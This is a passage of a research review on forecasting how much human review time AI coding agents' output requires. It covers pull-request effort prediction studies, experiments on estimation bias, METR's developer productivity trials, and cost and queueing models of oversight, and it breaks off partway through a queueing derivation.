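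The new measures raised the explained share of variation in effort from about 72% to 80%. Checking and correcting the model's output mattered most, more than any characteristic of the code, so an estimate based only on the size of the finished code will miss much of the human work.

It is less clear that the new measures help forecast that work. The number of times a developer corrects the model helps explain how long a task took, but a planner knows that number only after the task is done. To use corrections in a forecast, the planner would have to predict them first, from past tasks or a trial run. The experiment also measured the developers' whole effort on a task, of which review is only one part.

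### Predicting the review effort of pull requests

Two 2026 studies come closer to the planner's problem by trying to predict how much review a pull request will receive, using what is visible when it arrives. Both use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that includes many from AI agents.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, analyzed 33,707 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 popular code repositories. They measured effort as the number of reviews and comments, and tried to identify the fifth of pull requests that required the most. Their 35 features included lines added and deleted, files changed, file types, programming language, the agent's name, and whether the description contained a plan. Their main model excluded features available only after submission, such as automated test results.

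Dao and colleagues scored their model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.957 when trained on older pull requests and tested on newer ones. The number of changed lines alone scored 0.933, so the other features added little. A team that set aside the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would have caught 69% of the high-effort ones.

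Scores were lower on repositories that were not in the training data. The full model scored 0.83. Size alone scored only 0.65, probably because projects differ in how much their reviewers comment on a change of a given size. A language model given only the description scored a nearly useless 0.52. These scores are more relevant to an organization that has to use a model built elsewhere.

High-effort pull requests are also easier to identify than they might seem, because many of the others may have had no real review. Maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests within a minute. The median change among these was 68 lines, more than most people can read carefully in that time. Either someone examined the code before opening the pull request, or nobody examined it. The model was therefore partly predicting whether reviewers would leave any trace, and we can learn little from its scores about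 how much review the code needed.

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of predicting the amount of review effort. They used pull requests from both people and agents, with features such as the length of the title and description, the repository's popularity, the time of day, the kind of task, and the size of the change. Their models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in the time from submission to merging.

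These shares are already measured against a simple baseline, since always predicting the mean explains 0% of the variation. But they are based on squared errors, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 11%, and explaining 12% reduces it by about 6%. The predictions were off by one comment and by 24 hours on average. Pansuriya and colleagues did not report how far off always predicting the median would have been.

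They also predicted whether maintainers would accept a pull request. Their best models scored 0.958 on F1, a common measure of accuracy that combines missed cases with false alarms. But maintainers had accepted nearly 92% of the pull requests, so a rule that always predicts acceptance scored 0.957. The models could rank pull requests by likelihood of acceptance, but much less accurately than the F1 score suggests, with an AUC of up to 0.676. That ranking might still help a team decide what to look at first.

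The two studies disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because they attempted different tasks. Dao and colleagues tried to separate high-effort pull requests from the rest, while Pansuriya and colleagues tried to predict how much effort each one would take. Kemerer's uncalibrated formulas similarly distinguished large projects from small ones but got the months of effort wrong. A ranking is enough to decide which changes an experienced reviewer should see, but budgeting review capacity requires estimates of the effort itself.

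Neither study measured hours of review. Comment counts miss most of the work when a reviewer reads a change carefully for half an hour and approves it without comment. Time to merge overstates the work because it includes nights, weekends and waiting for a reviewer to become free. Pansuriya and colleagues think such delays are one reason their models explained so little of the variation in time to merge. The link between a change's features and the minutes a person spends reading it could therefore be stronger or weaker than either study found.

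### What an operator knows before the agents run

The size of the change, the best predictor in both studies, is known only after an agent has finished its work, as are the number of files it touched and the length of its description. Test failures are known later still. Before deployment, the operator knows which agent will run and which repositories, programming languages and kinds of task it will work on. The operator also knows the permissions, tools and approval rules, but neither study had data on those.

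Most of the predictive power measured so far seems to come from features of the finished work. In familiar repositories, Dao and colleagues achieved most of their full result with size alone. In new repositories, other features made up much of the difference, but many of these also describe the finished change. For instance, the names and locations of the changed files alone scored 0.75.

None of these studies tested a model that used only what an operator knows beforehand, so the accuracy of such a model is unknown. All of Pansuriya and colleagues' features together explain 20% of the variation in comments, which suggests a rough ceiling on what the repository, the language and the kind of task can explain in the same data. Alaswad and colleagues' figure of 72% is much higher, and teams usually assign story points before they start work, but it comes from a controlled experiment, which removes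 many of the differences between projects and teams that make public pull requests hard to predict.

An operator knows in advance which agent it has chosen, but differences in merge times between agents may not reflect review effort. Maintainers merged 42.9% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex within a minute, against 2.9% for Claude, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. These large differences may well come from how people use the agents. If Codex users tend to read the code before they open a pull request, the review still happens but leaves no record. Switching from Copilot to Codex would therefore not necessarily eliminate an operator's review work. The data also describe older versions of these agents, and the current ones may behave differently.

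An operator can set some features of the work in advance. Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request after feedback if they had stated a plan, and an operator can require a plan. This is a correlation, so requiring one may not have the same effect. An operator can also limit size before the agents start by rejecting any change above, say, 300 lines, but the agents may then split their work into more pull requests, and the total amount of reading might not fall.

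Weak predictions for single pull requests matter less for a budget, because a planner needs only the weekly total. Suppose reviews take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 18 minutes, and nobody can predict which ones will be long. A thousand reviews would take about 200 hours. If their lengths vary independently, the total would typically differ from that by only about 9.5 hours, or 5%, because long and short reviews mostly cancel out. Faults shared by many pull requests and the occasional day-long review would make the weekly totals vary more.

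An error in the assumed average does not cancel out across reviews. If the true average is 16 minutes and the planner assumed 12, the team will be 67 hours short every week. With the same spread, a trial of 100 reviews would usually estimate the average to within about 1.8 minutes, or 15%. None of the studies of pull requests gives a comparable figure for minutes of review. Kemerer's test shows how inaccurate a formula can be when its constants come from somewhere else.

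## Experiments on optimism and overconfidence in estimators

Until a fleet has its own review records, its planner has to rely partly on someone's judgment of how long the work will take. Experiments show that people repeatedly make some mistakes in such judgments, and a few of those mistakes have known corrections.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the "planning fallacy", the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects have run late. They wrote that a person can predict how long a task will take by thinking through its steps or by looking at how long similar tasks took. Someone estimating review time could picture opening a change, reading it and approving it, or look up how long the last 50 reviews took. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people mostly picture the steps.

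Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested how far off such predictions are. An interviewer phoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses and asked when they would submit, and also when they would submit if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

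On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Only 30% finished by the date they had given as their most accurate estimate, and 49% by their worst-case date. The 56-day average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true average was higher.

The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77).

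The worst-case dates were 7 days too early on average, compared with 22 days for the ordinary predictions. But they were no more accurate for the typical student, missing by an average of about 23 days in one direction or the other. A review budget pools many tasks, so a smaller average underestimate is useful even if individual predictions are no more accurate. For other kinds of work, though, worst-case guesses may not be close to the true average.

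In a later study in the same paper, students who thought aloud while predicting completion times talked mainly about how the coming work would unfold. When they explained why they had missed earlier predictions, they tended to blame outside causes specific to each occasion. A planner can easily do the same by dismissing last month's long reviews as the result of one unusual migration.

These students predicted when they would finish, but a review budget requires an estimate of working hours. A student who correctly estimates the work left on a thesis can still finish it late because they spent the week on another course. So we can't infer from the 22-day delay how far a planner will underestimate review hours.

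But people also underestimate working time. In their book *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which teams built a Lego model. Two-person teams predicted 23 minutes of combined work and needed 36. Four-person teams predicted 30 minutes and needed 53. The larger teams had allowed for some extra coordination, but too little. Reviewers who handle separate changes probably need less coordination than people assembling one model, but a planner who doubles the number of reviewers shouldn't assume that this adds no coordination time.

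### Ranges that are too narrow

An estimate can be biased, with a center that is too low, or overconfident, with a range that is too narrow. Suppose a planner forecasts 40 hours of review a week and is 90% sure that the actual figure will fall between 36 and 44. If the next five weeks need 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 hours, the forecast is biased, and adding 13 hours would correct it. If those weeks instead need 25, 30, 40, 50 and 55 hours, the forecast is unbiased because they average 40, but the range contains only one of the five weeks and should be much wider.

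Jørgensen and colleagues asked 20 professionals at the Norwegian division of an e-commerce software company to estimate the effort for a project that the company had already completed. None of them knew the project, and each worked alone from the customer's specification. They estimated the most likely effort, then gave a minimum and maximum that they were 90% sure would contain the actual effort. The project had taken about 2,400 hours, and only 2 of the 20 ranges included that figure.

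Bias caused much of this failure. All 20 estimates of the most likely effort were below 2,400 hours, and they averaged 1,088. Everyone also estimated the same project, so bad luck on that project could have made nearly all of them miss. The project's leader recalled no exceptional problems, but one project is still weak evidence about overconfidence in general.

The same paper has better evidence from three industrial projects, whose developers had estimated a minimum and maximum effort for each of 49 activities. They thought the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside these limits, although nobody had asked them for a specific confidence level. The estimates showed little bias, since the projects' total effort came within 6% to 15% of them and activities missed their ranges on both sides. But the ranges contained the actual effort for only 21% to 44% of activities, depending on the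 project. To cover about 90% of its activities, one project would have needed ranges more than eight times as wide. For an activity expected to take 10 hours, the range would have to be 30 hours wide instead of 3.5.

People also seem to pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computer science students for ranges on a programming task, giving each student a single confidence level of 50%, 75%, 90% or 99%. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, a 99% range should be almost four times as wide as a 50% range, but the students' 99% ranges were no wider than their 50% ones. Students asked for both would probably have made the 99% range wider. Still, a planner who asks a reviewer for a 90% range will usually ask for only that one.

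Professionals have a reason to keep their ranges narrow. One developer feared that others would take a wide range as "a total lack of competence". To see whether managers think this way, the researchers showed 37 software professionals the records of two imaginary developers who had both claimed 90% confidence in their ranges for the same five tasks. Three of the first developer's narrow ranges contained the actual effort, compared with four of the second developer's wide ranges. Thirty-five of the 37 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, even though they could see these results.

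### Anchors and irrelevant information

Anchoring is a bias that pulls people's estimates toward a number they saw beforehand. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65 papers on biases in the field and found that anchoring was the most studied.

In one of the experiments that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report, software professionals estimated the effort for a task after hearing what the customer expected. The instructions told them to ignore the customer's figure. The median estimates were as follows:

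| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| None given | 160 hours |
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

A figure of four hours was absurd for this task, but it still lowered the estimates more than a figure of 40 hours did. In other experiments, professionals said the customer's figure had affected them only a little or not at all.

A fleet's planner will often have an anchor too. If a manager has already said that four reviewers should be enough, everyone who then estimates the demand has in effect heard a figure of 32 hours a day. It is safest to collect the estimates before anyone announces a target.

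Anchors also affect estimates in paid work. In a field experiment, researchers hired software companies to give second opinions on the effort a project would need. A statement that the work should be finished within three weeks had the strongest effect, lowering the estimates. A tight deadline should have raised them if anything, because a larger team needs more coordination. The effects were somewhat weaker than in laboratory studies.

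At least one laboratory effect did not appear in a field experiment. In the laboratory, developers who read a short specification gave a median estimate of 66 hours, while those who read the same specification followed by a long, irrelevant paragraph about the customer's dating business gave a median of 90 hours. But when researchers sent companies either a short or a much longer version of one specification, the median estimates were about the same. So we should be cautious about applying the size of any laboratory effect to a real budget.

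An earlier estimate can also act as an anchor. Professionals who had just estimated a large task gave a median estimate of 195 hours for a medium one, while those who had just estimated a small task gave a median of 95 hours for the same medium task. Someone who estimates review time for one-line documentation fixes and then for new features may therefore set the estimate for new features too low.

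### The form of the question

A manager can ask how long 20 reviews will take, or how many reviews someone can finish in an hour. In experiments, people often give inconsistent answers to these two kinds of question. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that software professionals gave much lower effort estimates when asked how much work they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how many hours the work required.

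People asked how much work they can finish in a given period give more optimistic estimates when the period is shorter. In one experiment, IT professionals asked how much of a project they could finish in 20 hours said about 20%, which implies 100 hours for the whole project. Those asked about 100 hours said 50%, which implies 200 hours. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik suspect that this is a kind of anchoring on the stated period.

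A reviewer who says "two changes in 15 minutes" implies 7.5 minutes each, or 125 hours for 1,000 changes. If each review takes 12 minutes, the total is 200 hours. Asking how many changes a reviewer can finish in a given time is less misleading when the team can answer from its records. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that programming teams seem to forecast next week's output fairly accurately when they start from what they finished in previous weeks.

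The unit used for an estimate also affects the answer. In an experiment with 74 software professionals, those who estimated a small task in workdays gave answers equivalent to 88 hours on average, while those who estimated in hours averaged 45. For a larger task, the figures were 335 and 224 hours. The higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. A planner who compares two people's estimates should make sure that both answered the same question in the same unit.

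### Small tasks, large totals and breaking work into parts

People often overestimate how long small tasks take. A single review is a small task, but a month of reviews is a large one, so a planner might allow too much time per review and still underestimate the total for the month.

The evidence for a link between task size and optimism is weaker than it looks. Suppose a planner estimates 12 minutes for each of 100 equally difficult reviews, and chance interruptions make them take between 8 and 16 minutes. If the planner sorts the reviews by actual time, the "large" ones will look underestimated and the "small" ones overestimated, even though they differ only in their interruptions. Sorting by estimated time can produce the opposite false pattern when the estimates contain random errors.

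In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's comparison of 13 studies, all seven that measured a task's size by its actual time or cost found that people underestimated large tasks more than small ones. The studies that measured size by the estimate found little or no underestimation of large tasks.

Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the size of the task. In one, people estimated how long they would need to count the sheets in a stack of paper, and were more optimistic about taller stacks. Other experiments had similar results, so the effect is probably real for short tasks. Nobody knows how much it contributes to overruns on large projects.

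If people are less optimistic about small tasks, then breaking a large task into parts should raise the total estimate. In two experiments with office chores such as delivering letters and proofreading, participants estimated some chores one by one and others as a group. In the first experiment, people generally overestimated, and separate estimates increased the error. They were 9% and 10% too high for the two sets of chores, compared with 2% and 5% for the grouped estimates. In the second experiment, people generally underestimated, and separate estimates reduced the error. They were 0% and 8% too low, compared with 13% and 26% for the grouped estimates.

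Splitting the work into parts helps when people would otherwise guess too low, as they probably would for a fleet's total hours. It can also fail, because an estimator may leave parts out. Among the 20 professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project, the software developers broke the work down in the most detail and gave the lowest estimates, averaging 665 hours. The managers who dealt with customers averaged 1,487 hours and gave the only two ranges that contained the actual effort. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that the developers missed activities that a comparison with whole past projects would have included automatically. Each role had only five people, so the comparison is weak, but the explanation is plausible.

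Checklists can reduce such omissions. Software projects that used them had estimates 10% too low on average, compared with 38% for projects that didn't, though better-run projects may have been more likely to use checklists. A checklist for review work would include second reviews, questions to the person who assigned the task, and time spent running the code.

### Which remedies worked

Mohanani and colleagues found few studies of remedies for bias, but concluded from wider research that warning people about a bias, explaining its direction or giving them feedback once rarely helps. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a seminar where software professionals heard a talk on anchoring. The researchers then asked some of them whether they had written more than one line of code per hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. They warned both groups that the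 question was meant to mislead. The low-number group put their productivity at 12 lines an hour on average, and the high-number group at 35. The effect was even larger among people who had no talk or warning, so the warning helped a little. In another study, crossing out irrelevant text in black ink didn't fully remove its influence.

Thinking about what could go wrong doesn't reliably help. Two studies had people recall past problems or imagine future ones and found no improvement. In some other studies, people who had to list more risks became more optimistic, possibly because they struggled to think of the last few and concluded that the project must be fairly safe.

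Past experience helps if people use it. When Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their relevant past experiences to the task they were predicting, the optimism disappeared. Just seeing past results may not be enough. In an unpublished study by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, students predicted their time for a Sudoku puzzle, solved it, learned how long they had taken and predicted their time for the next one. Many kept predicting that they would do at least as well as their best time so far.

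Feedback seems to work best over a long series of similar predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues point to weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races, who largely avoid overconfidence. These groups make many similar predictions, learn the results quickly and compare them with what they predicted. Software developers seldom get such feedback on the ranges they estimate. Reviewers of agents' work could get it, since they may finish dozens of reviews a day. Someone would have to record the estimates before the reviews begin.

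It can also help if the person who sets the range isn't the one who does the work. In one study, developers were strongly overconfident about their own tasks even though they could easily look up how accurate their past estimates had been. Other developers who saw the same records judged the uncertainty much more realistically. For the estimate itself, however, several software studies found that people were more accurate about their own work than about other people's, and no more optimistic. Reviewers could sensibly estimate the minutes themselves and have a colleague work out the range from past errors.

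Another remedy is to fix the range and ask for the probability. The planner could say, "You expect 50 hours. How likely is it that the work will take between 25 and 100?" instead of asking for limits that are 90% certain. The same method can test a single limit by asking how likely the work is to exceed 100 hours. Jørgensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which fixing the range removed the overconfidence, but this is only one experiment, and the researchers who ran it wanted to see the method tested in more realistic conditions. One reason for the result may be that estimators are judged less harshly for admitting low confidence than for giving a wide range. When the 37 professionals compared two developers with identical ranges, 15 preferred the one who claimed 90% confidence and 14 the one who claimed 60%, a far more even split than when the ranges differed in width.

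Asking for a best-case estimate before a realistic one can also counter optimism. People's realistic estimates tend to be too close to their best-case ones. When researchers asked software professionals to estimate the effort under ideal conditions first, their estimates of the most likely effort were 30% higher than they otherwise would have been, and more realistic.

Combining several people's estimates takes little effort and rarely does harm. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual estimates, because if the truth lies above the median, every estimate below the median is further away. Combining helps more when the estimators make different mistakes. Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, simulated four estimators and gave more weight to those with better records. With independent errors, the combined estimate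 had an average error 42% lower than the best single estimator's. With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, the gain fell to 4%, and at 0.8 the combination did worse than the best estimator. These figures depend on the errors that the researchers built into the simulation, but the same problem arises widely, for example when five reviewers have all heard the manager's target and so don't give independent estimates.

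Group discussion has had mixed effects on optimism. Groups of students became more optimistic than their individual members, while groups of software professionals became more realistic, apparently because they thought of more activities. In planning poker, each person writes down an estimate privately, everyone reveals their estimates together, and those with the highest and lowest explain their reasoning before the next round. In one study of real software work, planning poker cut the median error from 50% to 33%. Mohanani and colleagues caution that the method protects against anchoring on the first number spoken but not against optimism that the whole group shares.

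### METR's trial of developers using AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which tested developers' judgments about work done with AI. Sixteen developers proposed 246 real tasks on large, established code projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

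The developers expected AI to save time, and after the study they believed that it had. In fact it made them slower. Applied to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results are:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterward | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

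Doing the work hardly changed the developers' estimates. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw a direct comparison. Reviewers who read hundreds of agents' changes without timing themselves could likewise stay just as wrong about how long each review takes.

The slowdown is less certain than the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the developers reported their own working times, although the researchers also had screen recordings. Becker and colleagues warn that the result depends on the setting, where the developers knew the code well and the projects had high standards. The result also comes from the tools of early 2025, which have since changed a great deal.

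METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The first runs from 38% faster to 9% slower, and the second from 15% faster to 9% slower.

These figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. It now considers the data too unreliable to measure the current effect and is changing the design. It still thinks developers in early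 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in early 2025.

Other methods give much larger figures. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the study compared that with the time the staff had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so one of the two times in each comparison is an estimate. The study also covers only tasks for which the staff had chosen to use Claude Code.

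In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more measures of value. They could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

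AI tools probably save developers time now, but this doesn't show that people have become better at judging how much. METR's trial from early 2025 is the only study METR knows of that collected both people's own estimates and experimental results on the same measure.

None of these experiments asked people to forecast the hours they would spend reviewing agents' work and then checked the forecasts. In METR's trials, the forecasts covered whole tasks, including checking the AI's code, so a developer could be right about the total and wrong about the share spent on review. A proper test would also have to time the reviews directly, because some developers in the second trial found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they had worked on something else while the agent was running.

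## Formal models of review demand, queues and fatigue

In 2026, researchers proposed several formulas for the human oversight of AI agents. Older formulas cover queues and people who supervise several robots. Some of these formulas add up hours, some give how long finished work waits, and one describes how reviewers miss more as they tire. None of the studies below tested its formula on records of people reviewing agents' work.

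### ACEM: adding up checkpoints and rework

El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a successor to formulas such as COCOMO for software that agents write. The name stands for Agentic Cost Estimation Model. It adds together the cost of running the language models, the cost of infrastructure and the cost of people's time. People's time has two parts, which the planner works out for each task and then sums over all tasks:

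review cost = checkpoints × hours per checkpoint × reviewer's hourly cost

expected rework cost = rejection rate × hours of rework per rejected output × reviewer's hourly cost

The same formulas give hours of human time if the hourly cost is left out. In one of El-Ramly's examples, agents build a single form field. A person spends 10 minutes at one checkpoint, rejects 15% of outputs and spends another 20 minutes on each rejected one, so the expected time is 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 13 minutes. At $30 an hour, that costs about $6.50, compared with 38 cents for the language model. In a second example, a complex feature takes an hour to review, 45% of outputs are rejected and each rejection requires three hours of rework. The expected time is 60 + 0.45 × 180 = 141 minutes, more than half of it rework. El-Ramly chose all these inputs as illustrations.

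The number of checkpoints depends on the "HITL Intensity Score", a four-level scale of human oversight (HITL stands for human in the loop). The last column of the table applies the scale to an invented feature with six user stories (short descriptions of something a user wants to do). Each story has four tasks, and each task takes an agent ten actions.

| Level | When a person reviews | Intended for | Checkpoints in the example |
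|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minimal | At milestones, such as a finished feature | Low-risk tasks, well-tested agents | 1 |
| 2, standard | After each story | Ordinary business software, moderately reliable agents | 6 |
| 3, elevated | After each task | Safety-relevant or complex work, less reliable agents | 24 |
| 4, continuous | Before each action | Safety-critical or regulated systems, newly deployed agents | 240 |

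The planner picks a level based on the risk of the work, the agent's reliability, the complexity of the task and any legal requirements. High-risk work gets at least level 3 no matter how reliable the agent is, and safety-critical work always gets level 4.

A higher level can take fewer hours of review. If checking a finished task takes 10 minutes and approving a single action takes 30 seconds, level 3 in the example needs 240 minutes and level 4 needs 120. The single review at level 1 could take a whole day if the feature is large. The scale helps a planner set the number of checkpoints, but the planner still has to estimate how long each one takes.

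El-Ramly leaves ACEM's constants as symbols for each organization to fill in, and states that nobody has validated the model against real projects. The procedure for filling them in starts with a pilot of at least three tasks for each of 30 combinations of output type and complexity, or at least 90 tasks in total. The organization records the text the language model processes, the rejections and the retries, but not the time spent on review. El-Ramly mentions recording review times only in a plan for future research. ACEM also has formulas for converting function points and story points into language-model use, but not into review hours.

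A pilot of the minimum size, with nine tasks of each output type, would also give a poor estimate of the rejection rate. If the long-run rejection rate for a type is 15%, there is a 23% chance (0.85^9) that reviewers reject none of the nine, and the planner would then budget nothing for rework.

ACEM describes agents that work one after another, and El-Ramly leaves parallel agents for later work. Adding up review hours is still valid when agents work in parallel, but the total leaves out the time that work waits for a reviewer and any extra review needed because two agents changed the same code. The rework formula also has no term for repeated rejections, although the formula for the language model's cost does. The hours of rework per rejected output therefore have to include every later round, or the budget will be too small.

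### Thirty-fold differences between identical runs

El-Ramly says forecasting is difficult partly because one run of a task can use 30 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, as an identical run. If review time varied as much, a 10-minute average would be of little use for planning a day's work.

The figure is the extreme case from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, in which Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, repeated the same instructions 15 times on each of five tasks and found a narrower spread, typically a factor of 1.34. At that spread, if a run usually costs 30 cents, about two thirds of the repeats would cost between 22 and 40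 cents.

A large difference in tokens needn't mean a large difference in review time. At every step, an agent sends the model the whole history of its work so far, so the model processes the early material repeatedly. If each step adds one unit of text, a run of 10 steps processes 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 units, and a run of 40 steps processes 820, about 15 times as many. Both runs could end with the same 30-line fix, and a reviewer who reads only the fix would need the same time for each. Bai and colleagues also found that the more expensive runs reopened and re-edited the same files more often, which adds tokens without necessarily making the final change longer.

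Review time would vary more if reviewers read the agent's log, because runs with more steps produce longer logs. Longer runs may also produce worse work. Neither study timed reviews, so the size of the variation is unknown.

Smékal's results support running a short trial. Predictions of a new task's cost under different instructions and settings were typically off by 161% when they used only data from the other four tasks. One trial run of the new task, costing 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten runs cut it to 25%. Timing a few reviews of each new kind of task might improve a review forecast in a similar way, though nobody has tested that. Asking the agents for estimates seems less promising. When Bai and colleagues had models predict their own token use before starting, the predictions were too low and only weakly or moderately related to actual use.

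### Herbold's simulation of mixed teams

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) calculates how much of a developer's working week agents take up. It simulates a software team in weekly steps for two years. Agents write features, fix bugs, write tests and check code, while developers supervise them and do some of the coding. Herbold set up 432 scenarios that differed in the developers' skill, the pace of new work, the agents' capability and price, the cost of bugs, and how quickly shortcuts in the code slow the team down. In each scenario, a search program evaluated 20,000 possible teams to find the one that kept up with the work at the lowest cost per feature.

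A full-time developer has 40 hours a week and spends them in a fixed order:

1. One hour goes to coordination with each other developer.
2. Monitoring takes 2.5 hours for each supervised agent, or less if the project has good documentation.
3. The developer reviews proposals to change the program's architecture. A mid-level developer takes four hours for each.
4. The developer resolves problems that agents have escalated, at two hours each for a mid-level developer.
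5. Any remaining time goes to fixing bugs and writing features.

Herbold excludes any team whose developers would have no time left after the first two steps. This is the human-capacity condition:

supervised agents per developer × 2.5 hours × (1 − saving from documentation) < 40 hours − coordination time

Without documentation, monitoring takes one developer's entire week at about 16 agents. With Herbold's two higher values for the saving, 34% and 40%, that limit rises to 24 and 27 agents.

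For a fleet of 25 agents, monitoring takes 62.5 hours a week without documentation. Two developers have 78 hours between them after coordination, so they satisfy the condition. In the earlier example, the same 25 agents needed 200 hours a week because a person spent 12 minutes on each of 1,000 changes. The results differ because Herbold ties human time to the number of agents, not to their output. One feature-writing agent in the simulation can finish 178 features a week, which leaves about 50 seconds of monitoring per feature. Ordinary code changes in this model are reviewed only by other agents, which nobody supervises. An operator that requires a person to approve every change can't use these figures.

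The condition also leaves out architecture reviews and escalated problems. In Herbold's high-pace scenarios, 75 features arrive each week and 13% of them call for an architecture change. Reviewing those roughly ten proposals would take a mid-level developer 39 hours. Herbold still finds that one developer working ten hours a week can deliver the 75 features with the help of agents. The unreviewed proposals pile up, which slows the agents and makes them introduce more bugs, but the work continues. A team can therefore meet the capacity condition while most of its architecture review goes undone.

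The estimate depends on the 2.5-hour figure, for which there is very little evidence. Herbold notes that there are no data yet on monitoring time, and chose a modest figure because developers seem to interrupt agents rarely. That observation comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions of open-source developers working with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but they also pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, mostly by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Neither number measures monitoring time, because a developer can watch an agent for 20 minutes and accept the result without interrupting or pushing back. If the true figure were five hours a week, one developer could monitor only about eight agents.

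The estimated saving from documentation is also uncertain because it comes from two small experiments, with 20 and 12 developers, that didn't involve supervising agents. They tested how documentation and comments help people work with code.

### Why capability mattered more than token price

Herbold gave the agents three main levels of capability, with prices based on three Claude models. A feature cost $2.28 in tokens with the least capable agents and $7.60 with the most capable. But the best teams with the least capable agents cost 7.6 times as much per feature overall as the best teams with the most capable ones.

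Most of that difference comes from bugs. The least capable agents introduce 0.20 bugs per feature and the most capable 0.03. In the scenarios for a large business system, a major bug that reaches users costs $300,000 and a security bug $1 million. Since 44% of bugs are major and 7% are security bugs, an average bug costs about $202,000 if nobody catches it. The 0.17 extra bugs per feature therefore add an expected $34,000 before any testing or review. Even if the team caught 99% of them, the remaining 1% would cost about $340 per feature, far more than the $5.32 saved on tokens.

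This makes the result almost unavoidable given Herbold's assumptions, but they are debatable. Herbold set the agents' bug rates by treating each failure on a programming benchmark as a bug in the product. The costs of major bugs come mostly from estimates of the hourly cost of downtime, but many major bugs cause no outage. The direction of the result is still plausible for software whose failures are expensive.

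For a review budget, it matters more that monitoring takes 2.5 hours whichever agent is used. More capable agents save developers' time by escalating 1% of their work items instead of 3%, and by creating fewer bugs. With the two more capable kinds of agent, developers typically spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. So upgrading the model may not reduce supervision time in proportion to the number of errors.

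Herbold checked that costs changed in sensible directions, for instance that teams paid more when bugs were more expensive. Such checks can reveal mistakes in the program but don't show that real teams behave this way. Herbold leaves a comparison with real projects to future work.

### How long work waits for one reviewer

Adding up hours shows whether a team has enough reviewers in total, but changes can wait a long time even when it does. The simplest model of this waiting has one reviewer, who handles changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, independently of one another, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

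The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review follows in four steps:

1. Call the average review time S, and the average time a change spends waiting and under review T.
2. When a new change arrives, it finds on average N changes ahead of it, including any under review. Each of them still needs an average of S minutes, so the new change takes T = N × S + S. (With exponential review times, a half-finished review still has S minutes to go on average.)
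3. The average number of changes present equals the arrival rate multiplied by T. If six changes arrive per hour and each stays half an hour, three are present on average. So T = arrival rate × T × S + S.
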